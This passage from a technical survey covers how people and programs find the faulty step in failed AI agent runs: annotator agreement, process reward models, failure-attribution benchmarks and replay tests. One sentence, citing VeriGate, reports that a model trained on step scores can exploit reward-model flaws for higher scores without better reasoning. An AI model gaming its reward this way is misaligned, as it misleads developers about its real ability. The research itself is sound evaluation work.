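Agreement in the table is generally lower for longer runs, but the studies also differ in who labelled the runs and how. Expertise alone doesn't explain the figures. Li and colleagues labelled the *CodeTracer* runs themselves, with the reference solutions available, but their kappa was still lower than TrajErrBench's annotators had on customer-service runs.

A guideline helps if it settles questions that people would otherwise answer differently. For *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026), two annotators and a third expert each drafted criteria, then combined them through discussion. Under one of their rules, an agent makes an error only when it settles on a flawed direction, not while it is still exploring several hypotheses. In the physics pilot, the annotators disagreed most about how to treat exploration, and they worked out their rule only afterwards.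 But guidelines don't guarantee agreement. The students who labelled LongRCA Bench still disagreed, even though they had detailed rules and had practised on 100 runs.

Some studies also removed the hardest runs. *TrajAudit* started with 500 runs and removed those with ambiguous tasks, those whose tests checked unstated requirements, and those with more than one failing test, which left 102. This is a sensible way to get runs with a single clear fault, but a kappa of 0.78 on those runs is little evidence of how well people would agree on the other 398.

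TrajErrBench annotated 110 coding runs but calculated agreement on only 86, after dropping the 24 in which no two annotators chose the same step. At least one of the three pairs of annotators therefore agreed on every remaining run, so pairwise agreement couldn't have been below 33.3%. Including the dropped runs lowers it from 66.7% to about 52%, which is much closer to the LongRCA Bench figure.

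### Suggestions from a model

TrajErrBench's annotators also saw answers from three language models before choosing their own. The models and the annotators all had the run, the correct task specification and details of the failure. Suggestions can help people understand a long run, but they can also anchor people, keeping them too close to the first answer they see.

Anchoring can raise agreement while making the labels worse. Suppose two annotators are each right 70% of the time and never make the same mistake. They agree on $0.7^2 = 49\%$ of runs. Now both see a suggestion that is right 60% of the time, and each independently adopts it in half the runs without checking. Their accuracy falls to 65%, but their agreement rises to about 58% because they sometimes both adopt the same wrong suggestion.

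TrajErrBench checked whether the models' suggestions anchored annotators by measuring how often each model's suggestion matched the final label. Match rates ranged from 53.2% to 76.8% on customer-service runs and from 31.4% to 55.8% on coding runs. The paper notes that no single model consistently determined the labels. That rules out wholesale copying from one model, but annotators could still have chosen among the three suggestions instead of looking for a fourth answer. Having some annotators label the same runs without suggestions would be a better test.

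GPT-5.4's suggestions matched the final labels in 55.8% of the coding runs, but in only 10.5% when the researchers tested the same model without the failure details or the correct specification. The extra information may have made the model much better at finding the fault. But the annotators had seen the first set of suggestions and not the second, so part of the difference may come from their anchoring on it.

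In *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), annotators also saw a program's proposed diagnosis, along with screenshots from before and after each action. Two people labelled each run separately, and before discussing it they chose the same step in 85.8% of runs. Copying the program's proposal probably doesn't explain most of this agreement. On the largest group of runs, the best versions of the program matched the final human label only 29.2% of the time, so if the proposals annotators saw were about as good, they usually rejected them.

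The screenshots may be a better explanation. In one run, an agent making a line chart treated "Points and Lines" as selected when the screen showed "Points Only". Both annotators chose that step. An error like this happens at one step and is visible in the screenshot, unlike a bad plan that develops over several steps.

Other parts of a protocol can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. A rule to choose the earliest of several serious errors leads annotators to the same answer whether or not that error mattered most. Li and colleagues' rule that ambiguous steps count as incorrect has a similar effect. In Who&When, the experts checked labels that a colleague had written, so they too may have been anchored.

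*TrajAudit* tested the accuracy of its labels more directly. For 30 of its runs, annotators replaced the labelled step with a corrected one, without consulting the reference solution, and let the agent continue. All 30 succeeded. This is good evidence that correcting the labelled step was enough, though, as the paper says, it doesn't prove that the step was the only cause. Running the same test from nearby steps would show how precisely the labels locate the fault.

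### The highest score a program can get

Wrong labels lower the score of even a perfect program. If each run has one true faulty step and the published label is right 80% of the time, a program that always finds the true step scores 80%.

Agreement between annotators roughly indicates this ceiling. If two annotators are each right with probability $q$, and they never make the same mistake, they agree with probability $q^2$. The 40.3% agreement in LongRCA Bench then implies that each student was right about $\sqrt{0.403} \approx 63\%$ of the time. A perfect program would score about 63% against one student's labels, or lower if the students shared some mistakes.

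The published labels should be better than that, because two experts reviewed the disagreements and the team removed 60 of the 1,200 runs it checked. Still, a second human may be a fairer standard than 100%. The best program that Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested found the labelled step in 24.1% of runs, which looks less hopeless beside the students' 40.3% agreement with one another. (The students' figure comes from a subset of the runs and from labels that nobody had yet reviewed, so the comparison is loose.)

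Noisy labels don't necessarily change which program comes first. The LongRCA Bench team drew one of the available human labels for each of the 294 runs and repeated this 10,000 times, and the same program came first every time. But scores can depend on whose labels a researcher uses. In *AlphaDiana*, a language model's judgements about error types agreed with one annotator 91.5% of the time and with the other 84.5%.

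A program can also score higher than its true accuracy if it repeats errors in the labels. In *ReCast* (2026), three language models voted on the faulty step in 1,496 failed runs. All the valid votes agreed in 766 runs, two of three agreed in 346, and people reviewed the remaining 384. A program built on one of those models, or a similar one, is likely to repeat some of the labels' errors.

All of this assumes there is one right answer. In the Lyon booking, one annotator might blame the wrong month at step 2 and another the false note at step 7, and neither would be mistaken. If annotators split evenly between the two, a program that always returns step 2 scores 50% without being wrong. A benchmark could avoid this by accepting any step that an annotator had justified with evidence from the record. Dropping the disputed runs would also raise the highest possible score, but it would remove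 cases like the Lyon booking, where a complaint would be especially useful.

### From trained annotators to users

The figures for trained annotators probably overstate how well an ordinary user can find the faulty step in a long coding run. Most users have no training or reference solution, and they won't spend 27 minutes reading a log.

Lack of expertise matters much less when each step is easy to check. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, asked people without specialist knowledge to find the first mistake in language models' solutions to four kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically. The solutions averaged 5 to 12 steps, depending on the puzzle, and at least three people read each one. Their agreement was almost perfect, at 0.979 to 0.998 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance.

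The errors in the Lyon booking are of this kind, since anyone can see that a plan for March doesn't match a request for May. A user shown steps 2 and 7 beside the request and the hotel's page would probably recognise both errors. Someone who can't read code can't check a change to a program this way, even in a short run.

The best way to compare users with experts would be to have both label the same agent runs. Castillo and Hartson's trial with the film database did something similar for ordinary software, but it tested whether people noticed a problem, not whether they could trace it to an earlier step.

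Users also know which error they are complaining about, while annotators have to guess. A comparison should therefore record whether the user's answer helped the experts choose between errors they had already found, as well as whether the user identified the exact step.

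## Process supervision: judging every step

Annotators who label failed runs usually look for one step at fault. In process supervision, people or programs judge every step, and developers use those judgements to train or evaluate a model. Outcome supervision uses only a judgement of the final result. It would give the Lyon booking a single 0, whereas process supervision would mark steps 2 and 7 as wrong and the reading of the price as right.

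### The comparison in mathematics

Researchers first compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer in mathematics, where each line of a written solution is a step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared two models on grade-school problems. One learned from final answers alone, and the other learned to imitate people's step-by-step solutions. Their final answers were wrong at similar rates, 16.6% and 14.8%. But among solutions with the right answer, 12.4% of the first model's contained a faulty step, compared with 4.4% of the second's. The two raters of each solution often disagreed about its steps. The 12.4% would be 2.1% counting only solutions where both raters found an error, and 22.8% counting those where at least one did.

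In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved to harder problems and collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They trained a model on these labels to pick the best of many attempts at each problem, and it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it picked correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on final answers. Those two models had different training data, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of model on the same solutions.

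In both studies, labelling stopped at the first mistake. Uesato and colleagues counted every step from there on as incorrect, while Lightman and colleagues left the later steps unlabelled. Lightman and colleagues did this to keep the comparison between outcome and process supervision simple. Both reveal that a wrong solution contains at least one mistake, and the only thing process supervision adds is the location of the first one. Stopping early also saves labour. In the Lyon booking, however, labelling would stop at the wrong month, and neither rule would single out the false note at step 7.

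The 78.2% result is no longer remarkable. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 78.0% on the same kind of problem for a fairly small open model that made one attempt at each. The more important change since 2023 is that programs can now produce step labels without human labellers, though often inaccurately. Researchers also want these labels for agents, as well as for written solutions.

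### Training a process reward model

A process reward model reads the task and the run up to step $t$, and returns a score $r_t$ between 0 and 1 for the probability that the step is right. Let $y_t$ be 1 if the label for the step is "right" and 0 if it is "wrong". Training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \left[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\right]$$

Suppose a labeller marks the false note at step 7 as wrong. If the model scores that step 0.9, the step adds $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$ to the loss. A score of 0.1 would add only about 0.1, so training pushes the score down.

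To avoid paying for human labels, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used the success rate of continuations. A language model continues the solution $N$ times from step $t$, and a program counts how many continuations, $c_t$, reach the known answer. The label can be soft or hard:

$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{c_t}{N} \qquad\qquad y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c_t \ge 1\\ 0 & \text{if } c_t = 0\end{cases}$$

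They used eight continuations and hard labels. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with the resulting step scores as rewards raised its accuracy on grade-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%. Rewards from a model trained on final answers raised it to 81.8%.

These labels measure whether the run can still succeed, not whether the step was right. Suppose again that the Lyon agent writes the wrong month one time in ten, misreads the cancellation terms half the time, and has an even chance of catching each error just before it pays. The table shows what would happen if someone kept the run up to a given step and let the agent continue from there.

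| Last step kept | Chance that a continuation succeeds | Chance that eight continuations give a "right" hard label |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, reading the request | 71% | Almost 100% |
| Step 2, the wrong month | 37.5% | 98% |
| Step 6, the correct price | 37.5% | 98% |
| Step 7, the false note | 25% | 90% |
| Step 11, the payment | 0% | 0% |

Hard labels would usually mark both errors as right and always mark the payment as wrong, though the payment was correct. Soft labels would give the correct price the same value as the wrong month. The change in value from one step to the next, which Spellman's rule also uses, distinguishes the price from the month, but it still makes the payment look worse than the false note.

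Xie and colleagues found that hard labels in mathematics match human ones between 61% and 67% of the time, depending on the model. They then had another language model read each successful continuation and discount it if it succeeded only by correcting the step being judged. This raised the match rate to between 67% and 71%. The filter doesn't help when a correct step is marked wrong because the model fails later, so they also retrained the reward model several times, replacing labels that differed strongly from its predictions.

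The best labels for choosing between whole solutions may not be the best for locating errors. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares models trained on labels from humans, from a language model's judgements and from continuations. Human labels were best for finding errors, even with the least data, and continuations were worst. The order was reversed for picking the best of eight complete solutions. Developers should therefore not choose a reward model by how well it ranks whole runs if they want to find the step behind a complaint.

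*VeriGate* (2026) discusses a further risk of using step scores as the main reward in training. The model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model and get higher scores without reasoning any better.

### Why agent steps are harder to label

A line of a proof either follows from the earlier lines or it doesn't, but an agent's step can be sensible even when it fails. If the Lyon agent searches for rooms near the station and finds none, it has ruled out that area. Marking the search as wrong would teach the agent to explore less.

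Sampling continuations is also harder, because actions change the environment. Continuing a half-written proof eight times has no side effects, but continuing the booking from step 10 eight times could pay for eight rooms. Researchers need a simulated website or one they can restore to an earlier state. Zhang points out that giving a model the same text again does not restore the environment, and may not even restore the model's internal state exactly.

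Zhang also proves that a text log may not reveal whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent logs in on half the websites it visits, for reasons missing from the log, and every run succeeds. If those sites required a login and the others would have accepted one, logging in helps on average. If no site required a login and the other half would have locked the agent out for logging in, it hurts on average. The logs would be identical, so no method could distinguish the cases using only the logs.

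Instead of sampling continuations, one can train a model, called a critic, to predict the final reward from the history so far, and credit each action with the change in the prediction. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested a standard critic in two simulated environments in *From Outcomes to Steps*. They sampled alternative actions at the same point in a run, continued several times from each, and checked whether the critic gave higher scores to the actions that did better. Its accuracy fell towards chance for decisions far from the end of the run. This is a serious weakness for locating faults because the median fault in the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* came only 18% of the way through. Liu and colleagues also trained their critic to predict success directly and gave this prediction more weight when it was reliable, which improved success rates by up to 4.1 points.

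### How well models judge agent steps

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides human labels for all 8,509 agent steps in 1,000 runs, on tasks including web research, tool use and customer service. A step gets +1 if it is correct and makes progress, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. For example, a failed request to a valid web address gets 0, but repeating the same failed action without changing anything usually gets −1.

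Fan and colleagues use an error-propagation rule, under which every step that depends on a mistake also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. In the booking, the search for March hotels and the March price would both get −1 because the month was wrong, even though the agent read the price correctly. A developer can use these labels to see which parts of the run to distrust, but a second error can go unnoticed among steps already labeled −1.

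Two experts labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps (kappa 0.767). They had seen suggestions from three language models, which might have anchored them. To check, Fan and colleagues had other people relabel 100 runs without suggestions, and the new labels matched the old ones on 84.06% of steps. The suggestions may have influenced the experts somewhat, but they don't account for most of the agreement.

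Even by these strict labels, between 25.5% and 64.3% of the steps in failed runs were correct, depending on the set of tasks, and outcome supervision would penalise all of those correct steps.

Fan and colleagues then had 20 language models label the same steps. The best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. In 65.8% of runs, it matched the human labels on which step was the first error or on there being no error. Models tended to give too many +1 labels and had the most trouble with neutral steps. The value of such a step often becomes clear only later, for instance when the agent uses a page it opened earlier.

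On the longest quarter of runs in each set, step accuracy dropped by 3.8 to 13.49 points, depending on the model, and first-error accuracy dropped by 10.79 to 21.67. Newer models may do better, but the runs were short by current standards. They averaged under 16 agent steps in every set of tasks, compared with 426 for the *Marathoner* agent on its hardest benchmark.

### Step scores without step labels

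Two methods from 2026 score each step using probabilities that language models already provide, so nobody has to label steps or train a separate reward model.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare a model that has been through reinforcement learning with the reference model it started from. This kind of training usually includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the reference. If the training fully succeeds, the new policy $\pi^*$ relates to the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by

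$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\; e^{A^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

where $A^*(s,a)$ is the advantage of action $a$ after history $s$. Taking logarithms gives what they call the progress advantage:

$$A^*(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

For example, suppose after the request for May, the reference model gives "March" a probability of 0.05 and the trained model gives it 0.005. The logarithm of the ratio is about −2.3, so the word counts against the step. Oh and colleagues combine the values for all the words in a step, for instance by averaging them.

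They tested whether these scores could distinguish successful customer-service runs from failed ones. The progress advantage did better than the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, for three of four agents on airline tasks, but the judge did better for three of the four on retail tasks. They also used the method on Who&When, taking the lowest-scoring step as the decisive one. For the hand-built agent teams, it performed almost as well as a program trained specifically for that task.

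The formula is exact only for an optimal policy and the true reference model, which companies often don't release. In a small puzzle game where Oh and colleagues had the true reference, the method picked a successful run out of 128 for all 64 starting positions. With a substitute reference, it beat random choice by only 4.1 points. The method can also miss the faulty step if training never taught the agent to read cancellation terms properly, because the trained model may then give the false note as high a probability as the reference does.

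The other method, *TRACE* by Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), requires a known correct answer. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model gives the probability of that answer, given everything in the run so far. Let $S_k$ be the record after $k$ tool calls and $y^*$ the correct answer, which is $|y^*|$ tokens long. The remaining distance to the answer is

$$d_k = \epsilon - \frac{1}{|y^*|}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid S_k)$$

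where $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. The credit for the next tool call is

$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Suppose the distance starts at 4. Opening a useful page reduces it to 2, which gives a credit of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A repeated search leaves it at 2 and gives no credit. A misleading page then raises it to 3, which gives a credit of $\log(2/3) \approx -0.41$. The total is $\log(4/3) \approx 0.29$, which depends only on the starting and ending distances, so an agent can't collect extra credit by adding pointless searches.

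A search often helps only when the agent opens one of the results, so Tao and colleagues average each tool call's credit with those of the next few calls. They add this signal to the usual reward for a correct final answer. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions, this raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's score from 30.0 to 35.6 and a 30-billion-parameter agent's from 36.4 to 42.6, compared with training on outcomes alone. Too much weight on the step signal, or averaging over too many later calls, removed most or all of the gain.

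Tao and colleagues say their method suits short, known answers and may not work for open-ended tasks or long outputs such as code. A hotel booking has no such answer, but a complaint could sometimes supply one. For example, "this room is non-refundable" states a fact the agent should have recorded. The page at step 5 would make that fact more probable and the false note would probably make it less probable, but Tao and colleagues didn't test anything like this.

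### A complaint as a partial label

We can use a vague complaint as a partial label meaning that at least one step in the candidate set is bad, though it can't label each step. No published work seems to have trained a process reward model on complaints this way. But the loss is easy to derive, because Lightman and colleagues score a whole solution by multiplying the scores of its steps.

If $C$ is the candidate set, the probability that every step in it is right is the product of their scores:

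$$P_C = \prod_{t \in C} r_t$$

The probability that at least one is wrong is $1-P_C$, so the loss for the complaint is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log\left(1 - P_C\right)$$

If $C$ contains only one step, this is the ordinary loss for a step labelled as wrong. If $C$ contains the whole run, the label gives no more information than a failed outcome does. For most complaints, $C$ contains several steps but not the whole run.

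To see which scores the loss changes, write each score as log-odds, $z_t = \log\frac{r_t}{1-r_t}$. The downward push on step $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_C}{\partial z_t} = \frac{P_C}{1-P_C}\,(1-r_t)$$

Within the set, the push is proportional to $1-r_t$, so most of it goes to the steps that the model already rates as doubtful.

Suppose a model assigns a score of 0.6 to both the wrong month and the false note, and 0.95 to every other step. The user says, "It went wrong after the search." If the user means the hotel search, the candidate set is steps 4 to 12, $P_C = 0.95^8 \times 0.6 \approx 0.40$, and the loss is about 0.51. The false note gets a push of 0.26, and the other eight steps get 0.03 each.

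If a program interprets the complaint as being about the search for reviews, the set shrinks to steps 9 to 12, which leaves out the two real errors. $P_C = 0.95^4 \approx 0.81$ and the loss rises to about 1.68. Each of the four steps gets a push of 0.22, almost as much as the false note got under the other reading. Training can reduce the loss only by lowering the scores of these four sensible steps, because the scores of the two real errors get no push.

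A wrong set therefore does more damage than a large one. A program can limit the damage by keeping several readings, including one in which the fault could be anywhere in the run. If reading $i$ has probability $w_i$ and candidate set $C_i$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sum_i w_i \left(1-P_{C_i}\right)$$

The last column of the table gives equal probability to the two searches and the whole run.

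| Step | Score | Push if the set is 4 to 12 | Push if the set is 9 to 12 | Push with three readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, the wrong month | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 7, the false note | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Each of 9 to 12 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Each of 4, 5, 6 and 8 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Each of 1 and 3 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

With three readings, the false note gets the largest push and the wrong month gets a small one. The result still depends on the model's initial scores. If it had given all 12 steps the same score, steps 9 to 12 would get the largest push, because they appear in all three sets.

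The model also needs examples of good steps, which could come from runs that pass a reliable check. Without them, it could reduce the loss to zero by calling every step bad. Steps outside a candidate set shouldn't count as good examples, since they may include the real error.

Finally, the label requires only *one* bad step. As the score of the false note approaches zero, so does $P_C$ for every set that contains it, and the training signal for the other steps in those sets weakens. The model could then fit the complaint without learning that the wrong month was an error. A second complaint about the dates would add a separate label for the model to fit. If the fault is a missing action, every recorded step may be sensible, and the partial label is false for any set of them. The program would have to score the gaps between steps as well to represent that case.

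## Locating the decisive step without a complaint

Most research on finding the faulty step uses no complaint. In this task, called failure attribution, a program gets the request and the record of a failed run and has to name the agent and the step responsible. The target is usually the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed.

Researchers test most methods on Who&When, the collection of 184 failed runs that three experts labelled. In these runs, 127 systems of cooperating agents tried to answer questions from two tests of AI assistants. Teams assembled by an algorithm produced 126 of the runs, none longer than ten steps. Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, produced the other 58, some of which last 130 steps.

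### Three ways to read a run

Zhang and colleagues, who built Who&When, tried three simple methods, each with a language model as the judge.

One method is to give the model the whole record at once and have it name the agent and the step at fault. In the Lyon booking, the model would have all the evidence it needs, including the request for May and the hotel's page. But it can return only one step, so it will miss at least one of the two errors. It may also choose the payment or the report, where the damage is easiest to see.

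Another method has the model check one step at a time for mistakes and stops at the first step the model flags. If the model flags the wrong month at step 2, the search never reaches the false note at step 7. The search would also stop at a mistake the agent repaired two steps later, or at a false alarm. If the model wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, the chance of reaching a fault at step 50 is $0.95^{49} \approx 8\%$.

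In binary search, the model judges which half of the record contains the mistake, discards the other half and repeats. In the booking, steps 1 to 6 contain the wrong month and steps 7 to 12 contain the false note, so either choice discards a real error. If the model picks the second half, it also loses the hotel's page from step 5, and nothing left in view contradicts the note about free cancellation. The search also can't recover from a wrong choice. Searching 426 steps takes nine splits, and a model that gets each one right 90% of the time finds the step in only $0.9^9 \approx 39\%$ of runs.

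The table gives the original 2025 results for GPT-4o, which didn't have the correct answers to the questions.

| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Everything at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

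On the short runs, all three methods found the step less often than random choice did. When Zhang and colleagues also supplied the correct answer, the step-by-step method found it 25.5% of the time and binary search 24.0%.

The methods were more useful for rough answers. Reading everything at once came within five steps of the labeled step in 43% of the hand-built team's runs. All three methods also identified which of that team's agents caused the most failures, so a developer with many failed runs could learn which agent to work on first, even if most individual diagnoses were wrong.

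### Following an error through the run

Later methods try to separate the errors that mattered from those that didn't. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, do this by searching along the dependencies between steps:

1. A language model describes how the task should have gone, using the request, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer. It doesn't see the agents' reasoning at this stage, because that could make a mistake look sensible.
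2. The model summarises the run at three levels of detail and marks suspicious steps.
3. It labels how the marked steps are related. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, introduce a new error or have nothing to do with it. The program drops steps whose effects never reached the result.
4. For up to three remaining candidates, the model judges whether a correction would have led to the right result. It takes the earliest that passes, then compares it with the two steps on either side.

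In the booking, the March search builds on the plan and the choice of hotel builds on the false note, which leaves steps 2 and 7 as candidates. Rafi and colleagues define their target as the smallest *set* of steps whose correction would recover the right result. If each correction repairs only its own error, the best answer for this run is the set of both steps. But Who&When has one label per run, so their search returns only one step.

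*TRAJDEBUG* focuses on what happened to each error. In its pilot study of 50 failed runs, annotators found 331 errors besides the labelled cause, and the agents later repaired 62% of them. Another 31% lasted until the end, and 7% remained but had no effect.

The method counts something as an error only if it can quote both the wrong statement and the evidence it contradicts. It groups errors that contradict the same evidence, then checks whether the agent corrected each one and whether it affected the outcome. An error stays on the list if it led to an irreversible action, if it shows in later steps or the final state, or if correcting it took more than half the run. A language model then chooses among the remaining errors. In the booking, "March" at steps 2, 3 and 10 would count as one error that began at step 2. The agent corrected neither this error nor the false note before it paid, so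 both would reach the final choice.

*TRAJDEBUG* found the labelled step 34.1% of the time on average across seven sets of failed runs, compared with 25.7% when the language model it uses read each whole record in one pass. The best model tested that way, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 31.3%.

Much of both systems' accuracy comes from how they condense long records. *TRAJDEBUG*'s accuracy on its own benchmark fell from 38.6% to 17.6% when it cut records short instead of summarising distant steps, but only to 31.3% without the tracking of repairs and effects. FALAT's accuracy on the short runs fell 10.3 points without its layered summaries and 4.7 points without its dependency labels.

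*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that traces information back from the wrong answer and marks where errors enter, spread or get corrected. It also adds a search for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. Removing the loop search lowered EMFA's accuracy on the short runs from 50.0% to 33.3%.

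### Learning from replayed failures

A model can also learn to locate faults from examples, but expert labels are expensive. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made labels by counterfactual replay, which means changing a step and running the rest again. For each failed run, a language model given the correct answer proposed a small correction to each step in order, and the agents continued from there. The first step whose correction led to success became the label. The researchers also corrupted steps in successful runs, and if a run then failed, the corrupted step became its label.

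This produced over 2,000 labelled runs, which they used to train an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. Half the reward was for naming the right agent and half for coming close to the right step. For a predicted step $\hat t$ and a labelled step $t^*$, the second part was

$$r_{\text{step}} = e^{-(\hat t - t^*)^2/2}$$

An exact match earns 1, a guess one step off earns 0.61, and a guess two steps off earns 0.14. After training, the model found the decisive step in 37.3% of the generated teams' runs and 20.7% of the hand-built team's, up from 5.6% and 3.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model, scored 38.8% and 19.0% without this training.

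In *StepFinder*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller network on about 4,200 failed runs written by a language model. The network ranks every step, so a developer can start with the top few. On the hand-built team's runs, the labelled step was among the top three 30.5% of the time, compared with about 13% for three random steps. The figure for the generated teams was 60.3%, but their runs are so short that three random steps would include the labelled one about half the time.

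### How far the scores have risen

The table shows how often each method found the exact step on Who&When when it wasn't given the correct answer to the question. FALAT's two scores are its best, and they came from different language models.

| Method | Generated teams | Hand-built team |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StepFinder | 29.6% | 23.0% |
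| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | 48.4% | 22.4% |
| EMFA | 50.0% | 32.8% |

EMFA's scores, from October 2026, are among the highest for the full benchmark, but its lead is small. Liao and colleagues report that it beat the previous best by 3.45 points on the hand-built team's runs, or two runs out of 58.

Scores for the same method also vary between papers. CHIEF, the method from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, gets 45.6% on the generated teams in Liao and colleagues' comparison and 41.3% in *TRAJDEBUG*. Rafi and colleagues got between 27.0% and 37.3%, depending on the language model. A difference of a few points in the table is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another. A larger benchmark would help, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a successor, Who&When Pro, with 12,000 failed runs.

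Much of the progress may come from better language models. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted newer models directly, without these methods. GPT-5.6 Terra found the step in 52.4% of the generated teams' runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the hand-built team's. Both figures are higher than any in the table, but they cover only part of the benchmark, apparently 63 and 28 runs. With 28 runs, a score of 39.3% is compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 58%.

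Zheng and colleagues also argue that models contain more information about the faulty step than appears in their answers. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen 7B, a small open model. The classifier picked the labelled step in 47.6% of the generated teams' runs, while the model itself picked it in 14.3% with the best prompt. However, the classifier had learned from labelled runs, so part of its advantage may come from learning where faults usually occur.

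Rough accuracy has improved much less than exact accuracy. FALAT's best accuracy within five steps on the hand-built team's runs is 53.4%, only about ten points above GPT-4o's 2025 result from reading everything at once. Developers who will read the surrounding steps anyway may therefore benefit less from the newer methods than they would expect from the exact scores.

### What fuller records add

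Some failures are hard to locate because the record leaves out the evidence. Who&When records what each agent wrote, but often not the instructions and messages it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers couldn't reliably find the fault in at least 21% of Who&When's runs from this record alone. Suppose the harness had cut the dates from the Lyon request before passing it to a separate planning agent. Without the planner's input, a developer would see that it invented March but not that it had never received "May".

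The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs from three systems, with each agent's inputs, the system's configuration and an environment in which the run can continue. A judging agent could look up the parts of the record it needed, and it also had the correct answer or test result. With the full record, it found the decisive step in 30% of runs. This fell to 19% without the agents' inputs, and to 17% without the configuration as well. Its accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell proportionally less, from 66% to 54%.

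Running the system again improved accuracy much less. When the judging agent could test candidate steps by continuing the run from them, its step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3% with the correct answer available. Without the correct answer, it rose from 26.1% to 27.6%, or about three more runs out of 220. Developers with a limited budget would do better to save complete records before building a way to replay them.

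The labels may explain part of the small gain. Chen and colleagues blame the step where failure became inevitable, so if a checking agent should have caught an earlier mistake, they blame the checker. A successful re-run with the earlier mistake corrected would show that the correction was enough, but not whose job it was to catch the mistake.

### Replay as a test of cause

In the "counterfactual" checks of both FALAT and EMFA, a language model reads the record and judges what a correction would have changed. A replay instead makes the correction and runs the system from that point. If the run succeeds, the system was able to complete the task from there with that change.

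A run succeeding after an action is corrected doesn't prove that the original action was wrong. The model that proposes corrections for AgenTracer is given the answer. It is told not to reveal the full solution, but a partial hint could be enough to make the run succeed. A hint works at almost any early step, so a sound step could be wrongly identified as the decisive one.

Chance is a bigger problem, because AgenTracer's published procedure tries each correction once and stops at the first success. For the version of the Lyon agent that never notices its mistakes, re-runs from step 1 succeed 45% of the time, so step 1 gets the label in 45% of cases even though it was fine. In the other 55%, the procedure corrects step 2. If each correction repairs only the error at its own step, this succeeds half the time, because the agent may still misread the cancellation terms. Step 2 therefore gets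 the label in 27.5% of cases, and no step gets it in the remaining 27.5%.

More generally, suppose a re-run from a sound step succeeds by luck with probability $q$. The procedure gets as far as a fault at step $t$ with probability

$$(1-q)^{t-1}$$

With $q = 0.1$ and a fault at step 20, that is about 14%. The procedure is therefore biased towards early steps, and a model trained on its labels may learn the same bias.

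The remedy is to continue from the same saved state many times, both with and without the correction, and compare the success rates. If these are $p_1$ and $p_0$, a standard formula gives the number of runs needed in each group:

$$n \approx 7.85\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

Detecting that a correction raises success from 10% to 50% takes about 17 runs in each group, if we want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% under the same conditions takes about 350 runs in each group.

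This method takes too much agent time to apply to every step of a long run. Continuing one of the *Marathoner* agent's three-and-a-half-hour runs from halfway would take about 1.75 hours, so even the easy case, with 34 continuations, would use about 60 hours to test a single step. Testing all 426 steps of an average run at that rate would take about 25,000 hours. In practice, one would have to read the record, choose a few candidate steps, and replay only those.

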